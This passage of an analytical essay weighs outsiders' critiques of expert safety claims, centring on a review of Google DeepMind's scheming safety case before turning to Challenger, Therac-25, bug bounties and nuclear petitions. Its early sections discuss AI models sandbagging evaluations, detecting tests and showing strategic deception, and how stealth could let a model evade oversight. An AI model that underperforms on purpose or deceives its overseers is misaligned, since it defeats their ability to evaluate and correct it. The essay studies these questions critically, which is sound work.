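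These examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents, and DeepMind was writing about sabotage. Knight Capital also lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Still, CrowdStrike's update shows that ordinary checks can miss a single very damaging change, so a saboteur might not need exceptional stealth. The appendix briefly mentions a better example, the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader concealed his bets.

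DeepMind had anticipated some related doubts about whether an AI is comparable to an employee. It had noted that an AI might act faster than a person and have more opportunities to do harm, and that a company might supervise it less closely to save money. The reviewers raised a new objection, which is that oversight of employees is not reliable enough either.

If the reviewers are right, a model could be dangerous with much less stealth than the most skilled humans have, so showing that it falls short of their level would not show that it is safe. DeepMind would have to test for a lower level of stealth or provide evidence that its oversight works. The reviewers also noticed that the case depends heavily on how well people supervise the model, although DeepMind presented it as an argument about what the model can't do.

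### What the tests can show

The reviewers also raised objections about the tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests, since failing all nine would show a weakness on only one kind of problem.

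The tests also mostly took place in single sessions. A model in use might learn about its situation gradually, or its users might tell it. DeepMind had acknowledged that its tests might be too specific, but the reviewers were the first to point out how much the tests overlapped.

So was the objection about sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. DeepMind had listed it as a possible problem, but the reviewers found no attempt in the paper to rule it out. Invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose that a model without some ability fails a test 95 per cent of the time, while a model that has the ability fails only 10 per cent of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Now suppose that there is an even chance that a capable model would fail deliberately. Its probability of failing rises to

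0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

and a failure is only 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7, times as likely if the model lacks the ability. The test result is the same, but it is much weaker evidence.

Sandbagging could also undermine both halves of the second premise. DeepMind's argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, which would be a useful safeguard if errors in testing them were independent. But a model that deliberately failed the stealth tests might well do the same on the situational awareness tests.

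Google DeepMind later looked for sandbagging when it tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, using automated checks and having people read transcripts. It found signs that the model had detected that its environment was artificial, but no sandbagging. This was a real test because it could have found a problem, though it might miss a model that underperformed without leaving any sign in its written reasoning.

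The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. In one of the stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's case.

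The reviewers wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need a demonstrated probability of failure of around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure. No AI company could do that, so the standard does little to distinguish DeepMind from other companies. The reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field. They argue that companies also need other kinds of evidence, such as proof that they control changes to a model after testing it.

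### What the claim covers

DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". That covers every way a misaligned model could cause such harm, but the argument dealt only with scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the paper, or say whether the claim applied to the model alone or to the model with tools and memory. It said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

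This objection was new, although the broad wording was deliberate. Barrett and colleagues understood from what they had learned before the review that Phuong's team had assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the broad claim depends on the same weakly supported premise about oversight. The reviewers recommended either limiting the claim to scheming in a specific setting or adding arguments about other kinds of harm.

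Phuong's clarification is the only response from DeepMind that they report. They do not say whether it commented on the draft.

### How DeepMind has used the argument

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision, which may have been unfair if it was only research.

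DeepMind's later documents make that standard more appropriate. In the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Yet it used the argument when outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests.

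Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, made the two abilities a formal part of its rules. If a model has enough of both that it might be able to significantly undermine human control, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If a model reaches neither this level nor any of the framework's other danger levels, DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. The rules appeared a few days before the review, but the timing alone doesn't show that the reviewers influenced them.

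The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. Phuong and her colleagues had partly anticipated this concern by limiting the case to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers pointed out that the case depends on models lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to build. Developers want a model to understand its situation, for example, because that makes it more useful.

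DeepMind's own results soon showed this happening. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a February summary of that model's abilities and tests, reports a success rate of almost 100 per cent on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had consistently solved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that by August a newer model was stronger still and could correctly recognise when it was being tested. It was no better at stealth, and DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the level of concern.

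DeepMind deserves credit for repeating the tests instead of relying on the 2025 results. But as models gain situational awareness, the safety case depends increasingly on their lack of stealth. This makes the disputed question of how much stealth a dangerous model would need more important.

### The limits of public text

Outsiders can find flaws in an argument once it is published. Barrett's team spotted many of the main problems on their first read of DeepMind's paper, before their detailed analysis. They also checked its sources and found that one DeepMind had cited on the need for situational awareness also described ways a model could go wrong without it.

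The reviewers could not tell whether a missing document was unpublished or did not exist. DeepMind may have had detailed threat modelling behind its claim about human oversight, or only the paragraph in the paper. The reviewers also could not measure how often DeepMind's staff catch a harmful change, which would be the best evidence on their most important objection.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, exactly which system and setting it covers, and when it would stop being valid. For each test, developers should explain how they chose the pass mark, what they did about sandbagging, and why the result should apply to real use. They should also name the weakest parts of their argument and say what evidence would overturn it. If some evidence must stay secret, they should say that it exists, explain what it contributes, and show it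 to trusted reviewers where possible.

The reviewers worried that criticism like theirs might discourage companies from publishing safety cases. DeepMind had made its argument easy to criticise by laying out each step and listing its own doubts. If it had published only the conclusion, the reviewers would have had much less to find fault with.

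## Signs that insiders had really dealt with a risk

Like DeepMind's reviewers, people who are told that experts have a danger under control often can't tell whether unpublished work supports the claim. There are ten objections to compare across the seven cases, because outsiders raised two separate objections each to DES, the colliders and Anthropic's reports.

| Case | Objection | State before outsiders raised it | Who was right | Evidence of earlier work |
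|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | It might ignite the air or sea | Investigated and answered, at least for the air | Insiders | Bethe's recollections and a 1947 laboratory history; the surviving calculation dates from August 1946 |
| DES | The S-boxes might hide a trap door | Investigated and answered in secret | Insiders | NSA's comments of 1977 and Coppersmith's account of 1994 |
| DES | The key is too short | Investigated, found real and accepted | Outsiders, though too optimistic about the cost of an attack | NSA's internal history and the Senate summary of 1978 |
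| Therac-25 | The machine might be burning patients | Closed by an untested assumption | Outsiders | A 1983 fault tree that left out programming errors |
| RHIC | Strangelets might consume the Earth | Not studied in detail | Insiders on the danger, critics on the numerical limits | Searches for strangelets, made for other reasons |
| LHC | Black holes might consume the Earth | Answered, but with a gap | Insiders on the danger, critics on the gap | A safety study of 2003 |
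| ChatGPT update | The new model flatters people | Noticed by staff, then closed by an untested assumption | Outsiders | Staff discussions and testers' doubts, but no test for flattery |
| Anthropic | A staff survey can't show that the risk from automated research is very low | Apparently closed by an untested assumption | METR on the evidence; both agreed about the risk | The survey of 16 employees and its follow-ups |
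| Anthropic | AI might have doubled the pace of research | Investigated, and conceded in private as possible | Unsettled for the July models | The private version of the August 2026 report |
| DeepMind | A model might do severe harm without exceptional stealth | Unknown | Reviewers on the evidence; the risk itself is unsettled | A short paragraph about human employees |

Seven cases can't show how reliable any sign is, especially when most of them are well known because of how they turned out. Chance alone could produce an impressive pattern. Suppose that insiders had handled the risk in three of the seven cases, and that a worthless sign also appeared in three, at random. It would pick out the right three once in 35 times. With eight worthless signs, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is

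1 − (34/35)⁸ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. In fact, each of the eight signs discussed here fails in at least one case, so they are more useful as questions to ask than as proof.

### Signs that outsiders can sometimes check

A dated record made before the objection shows that insiders did not invent their answer afterwards. CERN could point to its 2003 study when people later worried about strangelets at the LHC. But AECL, which made the Therac-25, also had a dated record, its fault tree, and this did not prevent the overdoses. Computing Cases' *System Safety* places that analysis just after the machine went on sale, too late to inform the decision to sell it. A missing record doesn't prove neglect. Before physicists tested an atomic bomb, they had examined whether one could ignite the air, yet no full calculation from that time survives.

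The purpose of the insiders' work matters more than its date. Konopinski calculated whether nitrogen would burn, the question outsiders later raised. The physicists who searched for strangelets hoped to discover them, so years of work left the danger almost unexamined. Still, insiders sometimes reduce a risk they never thought of. The Therac-20's circuits blocked a software error that nobody knew about. Leveson and Turner describe the pulse monitor that AECL later added to the Therac-25 as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Someone who finds no work on a specific objection should therefore also check whether a broader safeguard would prevent the harm.

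The most useful sign is probably a test or calculation that could have gone against the insiders. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case, they asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective. By this standard, the attempt to cause another accident with the repaired Therac-25 produced good evidence, but OpenAI's A/B test did not. Outsiders can often make this judgement without secret data if the company publishes its method. But a genuine test can still miss a risk. IBM spent 17 man-years trying to break DES and did not find linear cryptanalysis.

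Another useful sign is whether the danger lies within the insiders' own discipline. IBM and NSA had expert code-breakers, and the strength of an S-box depends on how well it resists code-breaking. AECL built radiation machines, but programming errors caused the overdoses at Tyler. Leveson and Turner observe that some companies new to software do not take software engineering seriously enough. However, the physicists who misjudged lithium-7 before Castle Bravo were working on the kind of problem they knew best.

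Outsiders can usually tell when insiders have a strong interest in one answer, but they learn little from that about which answer is correct. OpenAI wanted to launch a model that users liked, and it wrongly trusted the A/B test. Mangano worked for CERN, and his argument about black holes has held up. The NSA had a motive to weaken DES, yet the S-boxes were strong. An assurance deserves less trust when it comes from an interested party, but a calculation that outsiders can repeat is just as good whoever made it.

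### Signs that usually only insiders can see

Outsiders may hear that someone checked an argument without learning whether the checker was free to reject it. METR (2026) showed that it was free to do so when it told Anthropic in May that the company's evidence was inadequate, although their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto the review. Brookhaven's director, by contrast, reportedly asked his panel to explain why there was nothing to worry about. The panel was right about the danger anyway, so a constrained checker can still be correct.

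An independent checker can also fail for lack of information. This happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, explains that NASA held adversarial reviews before every flight, with people whose only job was to find flaws in the engineers' analyses. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers depended on briefings from the engineers who worked on each part and could challenge only what those engineers presented.

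People who notice a danger also need a way to tell whoever makes the decision. Teller's question about the atmosphere reached Compton through Oppenheimer. The doubts of OpenAI's testers also reached the company's leaders, who launched the update anyway.

On the night before Challenger's last flight, engineers' objections to the launch did not reach senior NASA managers. The forecast was unusually cold, and 34 people at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, discussed it by telephone from three sites. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching. The company's staff then left the call to confer, and its managers overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. According to Vaughan, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there had expected the launch to be cancelled. Senior NASA managers, who were not on the call,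 later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' objections.

Reports from the field also have to reach the designers. OpenAI heard the complaints about ChatGPT within days, whereas AECL received reports of injuries but failed to connect them. Sometimes the people affected find out first. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected and disclosed an intrusion before OpenAI identified its own test agents as the source. A danger such as igniting the atmosphere would produce no field reports until it was too late, so a lack of reports is no evidence that the risk has been dealt with.

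Companies can let outsiders see some of these signs. For example, METR publishes what it was allowed to see and what Anthropic had the right to remove. An outsider who knows only that "experts reviewed it" can ask for the same details.

### The normalization of deviance

Reports from the field can reach the right people and still lose their effect. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, calls this the normalization of deviance. She used an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors to reconstruct nine years of decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets.

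The boosters' joints had rubber seals called O-rings, which some flights damaged in ways engineers had not predicted. Each time, the engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, fixed that and classified the remaining risk as acceptable. One of the fixes was a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Later flights often came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. When new damage appeared, the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted, so they gradually tolerated more.

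The shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If every flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have returned safely with probability

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

so a long run of successes was likely even if the shuttle was very dangerous by the standards of ordinary aircraft.

The engineers examined each piece of damage but did not look at all the flights together. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with damage for every launch and found a clear link between damage and cold. Thiokol's engineers had been unable to prove their case on the telephone, although the data they needed already existed.

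Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) argues that this conclusion hides responsibility. He points out that NASA chose Thiokol's design although it ranked last of four for engineering, and that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. In his view, following the rules did not excuse the managers when lives were at stake.

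Allinson had published a rival explanation of the disaster, but his points about NASA's choices are strong. They weaken Vaughan's account of how the engineers came to accept the erosion less, because managers can be to blame for a decision even if it had come to seem normal to them.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but objects that following the rules does not prove good faith, since people can also use rules as cover. He adds that she had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried before the disaster than she realised. If so, part of the failure was that their concern did not reach NASA, which is a different problem from getting used to the danger.

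Normalization of deviance is also easier to identify after an accident than before one. Engineers often learn that a fault is harmless and rightly stop worrying about it. They are normalizing the fault if they stop worrying without understanding why it is harmless. NASA's engineers knew that the boosters were working but, as Vaughan notes, did not understand why they worked as they did.

### Fantasy documents

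Vaughan's engineers had flights and tests to learn from, but the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that the planners had never experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he calls some of these plans "fantasy documents". They make an organisation appear to have control that it lacks, and they serve to convince an audience that a dangerous system is safe.

Clarke found his subject in Alaska in 1989, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil. In an essay published by the University of Chicago Press, he recalls visiting the public library in Valdez, the town where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends. The library had a plan for a nuclear attack on the town but none for a large oil spill. The company responsible for the first response did have a spill plan, but Clarke found that some of the aircraft and some of the chemicals for dispersing the oil were in places such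 as Arizona.

In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) gives another example. The US Postal Service had a plan for operating after a nuclear war, which specified who would replace dead officials and what transport they would use. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

Such plans often seem credible because they resemble plans for smaller disasters. An electricity company knows how to restore power after a storm, so it uses a similar plan for an accident at a nuclear power station. But a storm plan does not have to deal with a melting reactor, or with emergency workers who leave their posts to look after their families. The resemblance makes a danger that nobody knows how to estimate seem familiar enough to accept. Clarke blames outside pressure as well as scheming executives. Regulators, courts, local governments and protesters all demand plans, and an organisation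 that admitted it had no workable one might not get permission to operate.

Guillén mainly criticises Clarke for wavering between saying that fantasy documents have no effect on what organisations do and saying that they make disasters more likely by encouraging people to relax. Guillén suspects that they do add to the danger, but thinks the book needed better evidence. Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from some disasters. Clarke's concept would be more useful with a reliable way to recognise a fantasy in advance. One partial test is to look for practical requirements that someone can check, such as whether the aircraft in an oil-spill plan are close enough to use.

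AECL's fault tree resembled a fantasy document in that it gave precise odds for computer errors the company had not analysed. But there is no evidence that AECL wrote it to impress anyone, and the engineers may have believed it.

### Cues that mislead

People often rely on more superficial cues, such as the insiders' general expertise. Expertise is evidence that insiders could answer an objection, but much weaker evidence that they have tried. Although the National Coal Board knew far more about mining than the residents of Aberfan did, nobody at the Board had properly examined the tip.

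A long safety document is even weaker evidence that insiders have dealt with a risk. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. The Ministry of Defence paid the original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to produce it, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. In September 2006 leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. The safety case had left 40 per cent of the risks, including this one, without a proper solution. Almost nobody at the aircraft's home base had heard of the document, and none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write it.

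Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry, thinks that consultants made safety cases long partly to justify their fees and to give the documents a "thud factor". A long document can also hide the main danger among minor ones. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them to look for risks, and he recommended shorter ones called "risk cases", written with the help of the people who operate the equipment. However, Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies suggesting that there was little evidence that safety cases were effective as a tool for regulators.

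A long document can still be sound, and the same format can hold a good analysis or a bad one. AECL, for example, used a fault tree in 1983 and again after the accidents. The 1983 analysis left out programming errors. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the study of component failures that accompanied the later fault tree cautiously assumed that the software would not limit any fault it had started. Readers can only discover such a difference by checking the assumptions.

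Insiders' confidence doesn't reliably show that they have dealt with a risk. Bethe and AECL were equally sure there was no danger, but only Bethe was right. A list of weak points, like the one in the physicists' 1946 report, shows that insiders have at least looked for them. But they may not have resolved them. DeepMind, for example, listed doubts about its safety case and left them unresolved.

A very small probability may be an opinion expressed as a number, even if it sounds carefully measured. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could have launched one every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, used the record of past performance to estimate the chance at about 1 in 100. Allinson explains that such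 tiny figures arose because assessors first described a failure in words and then converted the words into numbers. "Frequent" became 1 in 100, "reasonably probable" 1 in 1,000, "occasional" 1 in 10,000 and "remote" 1 in 100,000. If an engineer merely felt that an accident was remote, its probability was recorded as 1 in 100,000.

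## How often outside objections turn out to be right

Richard Feynman estimated the space shuttle's risk from past performance and came far closer than NASA's managers did to the fleet's eventual record of two shuttles lost in 135 flights. A similar count of outside objections would give a base rate, the share of all such objections that turn out to be right. Famous cases can't supply it, because people remember them for how they turned out. It has to come from settings where someone judged large numbers of objections, including the forgettable ones.

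### Reports of software flaws

Many software makers pay outsiders who report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. A good report describes a specific flaw and how an attacker could use it, and the developers can often check it by running the program.

The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, started a bounty for vulnerability reports in 2019. In 2025 they received about two reports a week. By early July they had found that about 5 per cent of that year's reports, or two or three out of roughly 50, described genuine vulnerabilities. The share had been significantly higher in earlier years.

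Poor reports written by AI were part of the problem, but they made up only about 20 per cent of the total. Without them, the genuine share would still have been only

5 ÷ 80 ≈ 6 per cent

The developers suspected that AI had also written many of the other bad reports, but they could not tell which.

LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes how curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried to reduce the number of AI-generated bug reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and three or four did before the rest stopped admitting it. Offenders he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. According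 to a headline in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, Google also paused its bounty for open-source software because of automated submissions, the vast majority of which were invalid.

Stenberg blamed people more than AI for the bad reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of over a hundred good reports made with AI's help that had led to corrections. Since the same tools produced both good and bad reports, a critic's use of AI is weak evidence about whether the criticism is right.

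Curl's developers had reason to dismiss reports, because they were judging their own code and were short of time. But anyone they wrongly turned away could embarrass them by publishing a working attack, so the 5 per cent figure is probably close to correct for that project in those months.

Bounty programmes often have a separate category for duplicates, which are reports of flaws that somebody has already found. A count of new flaws shows how often outsiders tell developers something they didn't know, but it understates how often outsiders are right, because duplicate reports are also correct.

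### Petitions to the nuclear regulator

Anyone in the United States can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to change, suspend or revoke a licence or take other enforcement action. NRC staff decide the outcome. The success rate of these petitions since the agency began work in 1975 depends heavily on what counts as success.

| Measure of success | Petitions covered | Result |
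|---|---|---|
| NRC granted the whole request | Decided 1975–2012 | 2 of 387 (0.5 per cent) |
| NRC granted at least part of it | 1975–2018 | 95 of 412 (23 per cent) |
| NRC granted part of it, or denied it but acted on the subject | 1975–2018 | 146 of 412 (35 per cent) |
| NRC issued an order | Filed in fiscal years 2013–2016 | 0 of 38 |

The 23 and 35 per cent figures come from the nuclear industry's trade association, whose general counsel was defending the petition process. Ginsberg (2018) argued in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process* that orders are the most extreme remedy, so counting them is a poor way to judge whether petitions work. She added that petitions often raise concerns that the NRC has already found and dealt with. If so, some of the petitioners who lost had, like people who file duplicate bug reports, raised a real problem that was already known.

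These totals also seem to leave out petitions that staff rejected at the first screening. The total rose by only 25 between 2012 and 2018, although 38 petitions arrived in four of those years. Counting the rejected petitions would lower the success rate.

The figure of two in 387 comes from a dispute in 2012. A panel of the NRC's own administrative judges had asked the staff to list every petition since 1975 that had won substantive relief, and the staff listed 142. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order*, the judges complained that in many of these cases, if not most, the action was "patently not substantive". Even one of the two petitions granted in full achieved little. It concerned antitrust conditions in the licences of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and the NRC only told the owner to report on how it was complying with a court ruling.

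Entergy, a company that runs reactors, then offered four examples of petitions that it thought had won real relief. Pilgrim Watch (2012), a citizens' group in Massachusetts, disputed all four. In one, a petitioner had accused the US Army of possessing depleted uranium without a licence. The NRC agreed and issued a notice of violation but no fine. In another, NRC inspectors confirmed a petitioner's complaint about safety valves at a reactor, but the agency decided no further action was necessary.

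Pilgrim Watch counted these as failures because the petitioners did not get the remedy they wanted, but the petitioners were right about the facts. The NRC can accept a petition's claim that something is wrong and still refuse to do what the petition demands, so the share of petitions granted misses some correct objections. The broader figure of 35 per cent also misses some, and it can include mistaken objections too, because the NRC may act on a complaint by asking the company for information and then conclude that nothing is wrong.

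The NRC also has a stake in the petitions it judges. Petitioners complained to its auditors that the staff reviewing a petition may be the same people who made the decision it challenges. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that staff had followed their guidance, but that the criteria for rejecting petitions were unclear. The auditors also found no sign that the NRC had ever carried out the periodic assessments of the process it promised in 2003.

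Lochbaum (2018), in *Potential Changes to the 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, pointed out that companies can appeal against NRC decisions but petitioners can't. In 2015, for example, NRC staff found the Byron plant in Illinois in breach of safety rules. The company appealed, lost, appealed to a higher official and won. Staff can therefore be wrong about companies, and presumably about petitioners too, but petitioners have no appeal that would show how often this happens to them.

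Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, said that the NRC had never granted one of the group's petitions but that the petitions had helped to resolve numerous safety problems. Their influence is hard to verify. In a case he described, another group, Beyond Nuclear, petitioned the NRC after an earthquake in 2011 shook the North Anna plant in Virginia more strongly than its design assumed. The NRC declined to take immediate action that November, but four months later it told the plant to look for seismic weaknesses and correct them "without unnecessary delay". By then the agency was tightening requirements for reactors across the country after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, so the petition may have made no difference.

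Entergy argued that if the NRC regularly had to grant petitioners' requests, regulation would have broken down, since the agency should find dangers before the public does. Pilgrim Watch agreed, but replied that regularly refusing them was also evidence of a breakdown. Both arguments are reasonable. A regulator would grant few petitions if it found every problem first, but also if it ignored complaints, so the low success rate is weak evidence for either explanation.

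### Alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have published long lists of health and environmental scares that they say came to nothing. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) gathered 88 of these alleged false alarms from published work and interviews, and compared them with later scientific evidence. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They judged only four of the 88 to be true "regulatory false positives": the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned.

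Four of the 88 alarms, less than 5 per cent, were false, but the study found clear evidence of a real risk in only about a third of the cases. In another third the evidence was uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that governments never acted on and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

The definition of a false positive was also strict. A government had to have regulated the supposed risk, and there had to be at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. The first condition excluded the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine, so the researchers classed the fear as an "unregulated alarm". This makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but a count of how often alarms are right should include the vaccine scare, which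 is one of the clearest false alarms on record.

The other condition was hard to meet because it is difficult to prove that something is harmless. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Mobile phones had not been shown to cause harm in short-term use, but their classification remained undecided because researchers knew too little about the effects of using them for more than ten years.

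By contrast, a fairly limited harm was enough for a risk to count as "real". An American research programme found that acid rain had damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests, but that most forests were not known to have suffered. Hansen and Tickner reasonably counted acid rain as a real risk, but someone who had predicted the death of forests everywhere would have been mostly wrong. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued more broadly that the study applied "a diverse set of questionable criteria" and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

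The choice of cases matters even more than the definitions. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles, several of which were written to show that people overreact to risks. The study therefore tests how far to trust someone who calls an alarm false. It is informative on that question because the critics presumably chose examples they thought were strong, and about a third of those turned out to be real dangers. It can't show how often alarms in general prove right, because it leaves out those that nobody disputed or remembered.

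Hansen and Tickner also had a point of view, and they concluded that fear of false positives is "misplaced", in a volume mostly about warnings that governments had ignored. The volume's editors had at least looked for contrary evidence while preparing an earlier volume, published in 2001. They invited industry representatives to submit cases of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

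Insiders also raised some of the alarms. Government health officials raised the alarm about swine flu after twelve soldiers fell ill at a base in New Jersey and one died. One member of their advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials didn't wait, and vaccinated about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

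### Forecasts of AI progress

People who know the field have sometimes predicted how fast AI would improve better than outsiders, though still not well. In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said about 2 per cent and the experts about 9 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Not all the experts worked at AI companies, so the difference reflects knowledge of the field more than access to private evidence.

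Results on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, show how quickly a forecast could go out of date. When the test appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2 per cent of its problems. In December OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent.

This record is evidence against dismissing forecasts of rapid progress as hype. But it is weak evidence of the forecasters' general judgement, because most forecasts of AI progress depend on the same trend. Someone who simply expected everything to move fast would have done well on most of them, but badly on nearly all of them if progress had stalled.

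People inside AI companies can also see models before release, so they already know part of the answer when they predict what the public will see a few months later. This advantage helps less with safety, because seeing a model early doesn't show whether it would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes when a test score or a revenue figure proves them wrong. Someone who wrongly says a catastrophe is very unlikely may get no such correction for years. NASA's managers got none during the shuttle's first 24 flights.

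Commercial incentives widen the gap between how well leaders judge capability and how well they judge safety. A leader who wants to attract investors has a reason to predict rapid progress, and this bias does little harm to the forecast when progress is in fact rapid. The same leader has a reason to believe that the company's models are safe, and this bias leads to underestimating the danger.

Forecasting skill in one field may not carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political and economic questions, and their skill did not help them much with AI.

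The forecasts do matter for one type of safety argument, which relies on what a model can't yet do. Outsiders who thought AI too weak to be dangerous have tended to underestimate it. An objection that such an argument will soon be out of date therefore deserves more weight than it would if progress had been slow. Part of Google DeepMind's case about scheming went out of date in this way.

### Which rates apply to AI safety claims

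None of these percentages would be a sound base rate for critiques of an AI company's safety claims. Curl's 5 per cent comes from reports by strangers who hoped to be paid and could produce a plausible-looking report in minutes. It might be a rough guide to how many of a large number of anonymous complaints about a chatbot are right, but it is almost useless for judging a review that took months of skilled work, like the one of DeepMind's safety case.

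The nuclear petitions are a closer match, because the petitioners were challenging experts on a complicated technology and had to support their requests with facts. But their success rate runs from 0.5 to 35 per cent, depending on the definition of success, and mostly reflects what the NRC was willing to do. The study of false alarms does not provide a rate for correct objections, but it gives a reason to be wary when a company or commentator dismisses a concern as just another scare.

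In both settings where judges dealt with objections as they arrived, most objections failed, but enough succeeded to make checking them worthwhile. This pattern probably holds more generally. The quality of objections also seems to depend on how much work they take to write. The share of genuine reports at curl fell as AI made reports easier to write, even though the same project was still judging them.

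The rate also depends on whether a critic claims that a safety argument has a gap or that the technology is dangerous. In careful expert critiques, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports and Kent's critique of the collider studies, claims about gaps have been right much more often than a rate for proven dangers would suggest. There have been too few such reviews to estimate a percentage, and reviewers may choose arguments that look weak.

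AI companies could make a proper count possible by logging each specific objection they receive, what they had already done about it and what they found when they checked. The log would need a separate category for objections that were correct but already known, because the NRC's figures mix these with other outcomes. Someone outside the company would also need to check a sample of the rejected objections, since a biased judge would wrongly reject some valid ones.

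## How to weigh a public critique of an AI company's safety claim

Until companies keep such a log, readers have only a rough idea of how often critiques are right, so they have to judge each one largely on its merits. They can do this in five steps.

1. State the claim and the objection exactly. A safety claim often covers less than it seems to. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers only catastrophic harm that is reversible, arises from use inside the company and has certain causes. A critic who shows that Claude misleads customers has found a real problem, but not a flaw in that claim.
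2. Work out whether the objection attacks the conclusion, the argument or the evidence. Suppose the manager of a swimming pool says the water is safe because chlorine kills germs and this week's samples were clean. A parent could attack the conclusion by showing that ten children fell ill after swimming there. She could attack the argument by pointing out that some parasites survive chlorine, or the evidence by noticing that staff take the samples at 7 a.m., before anyone has swum. If she attacks only the argument or the evidence, she can be right even though the water is safe.
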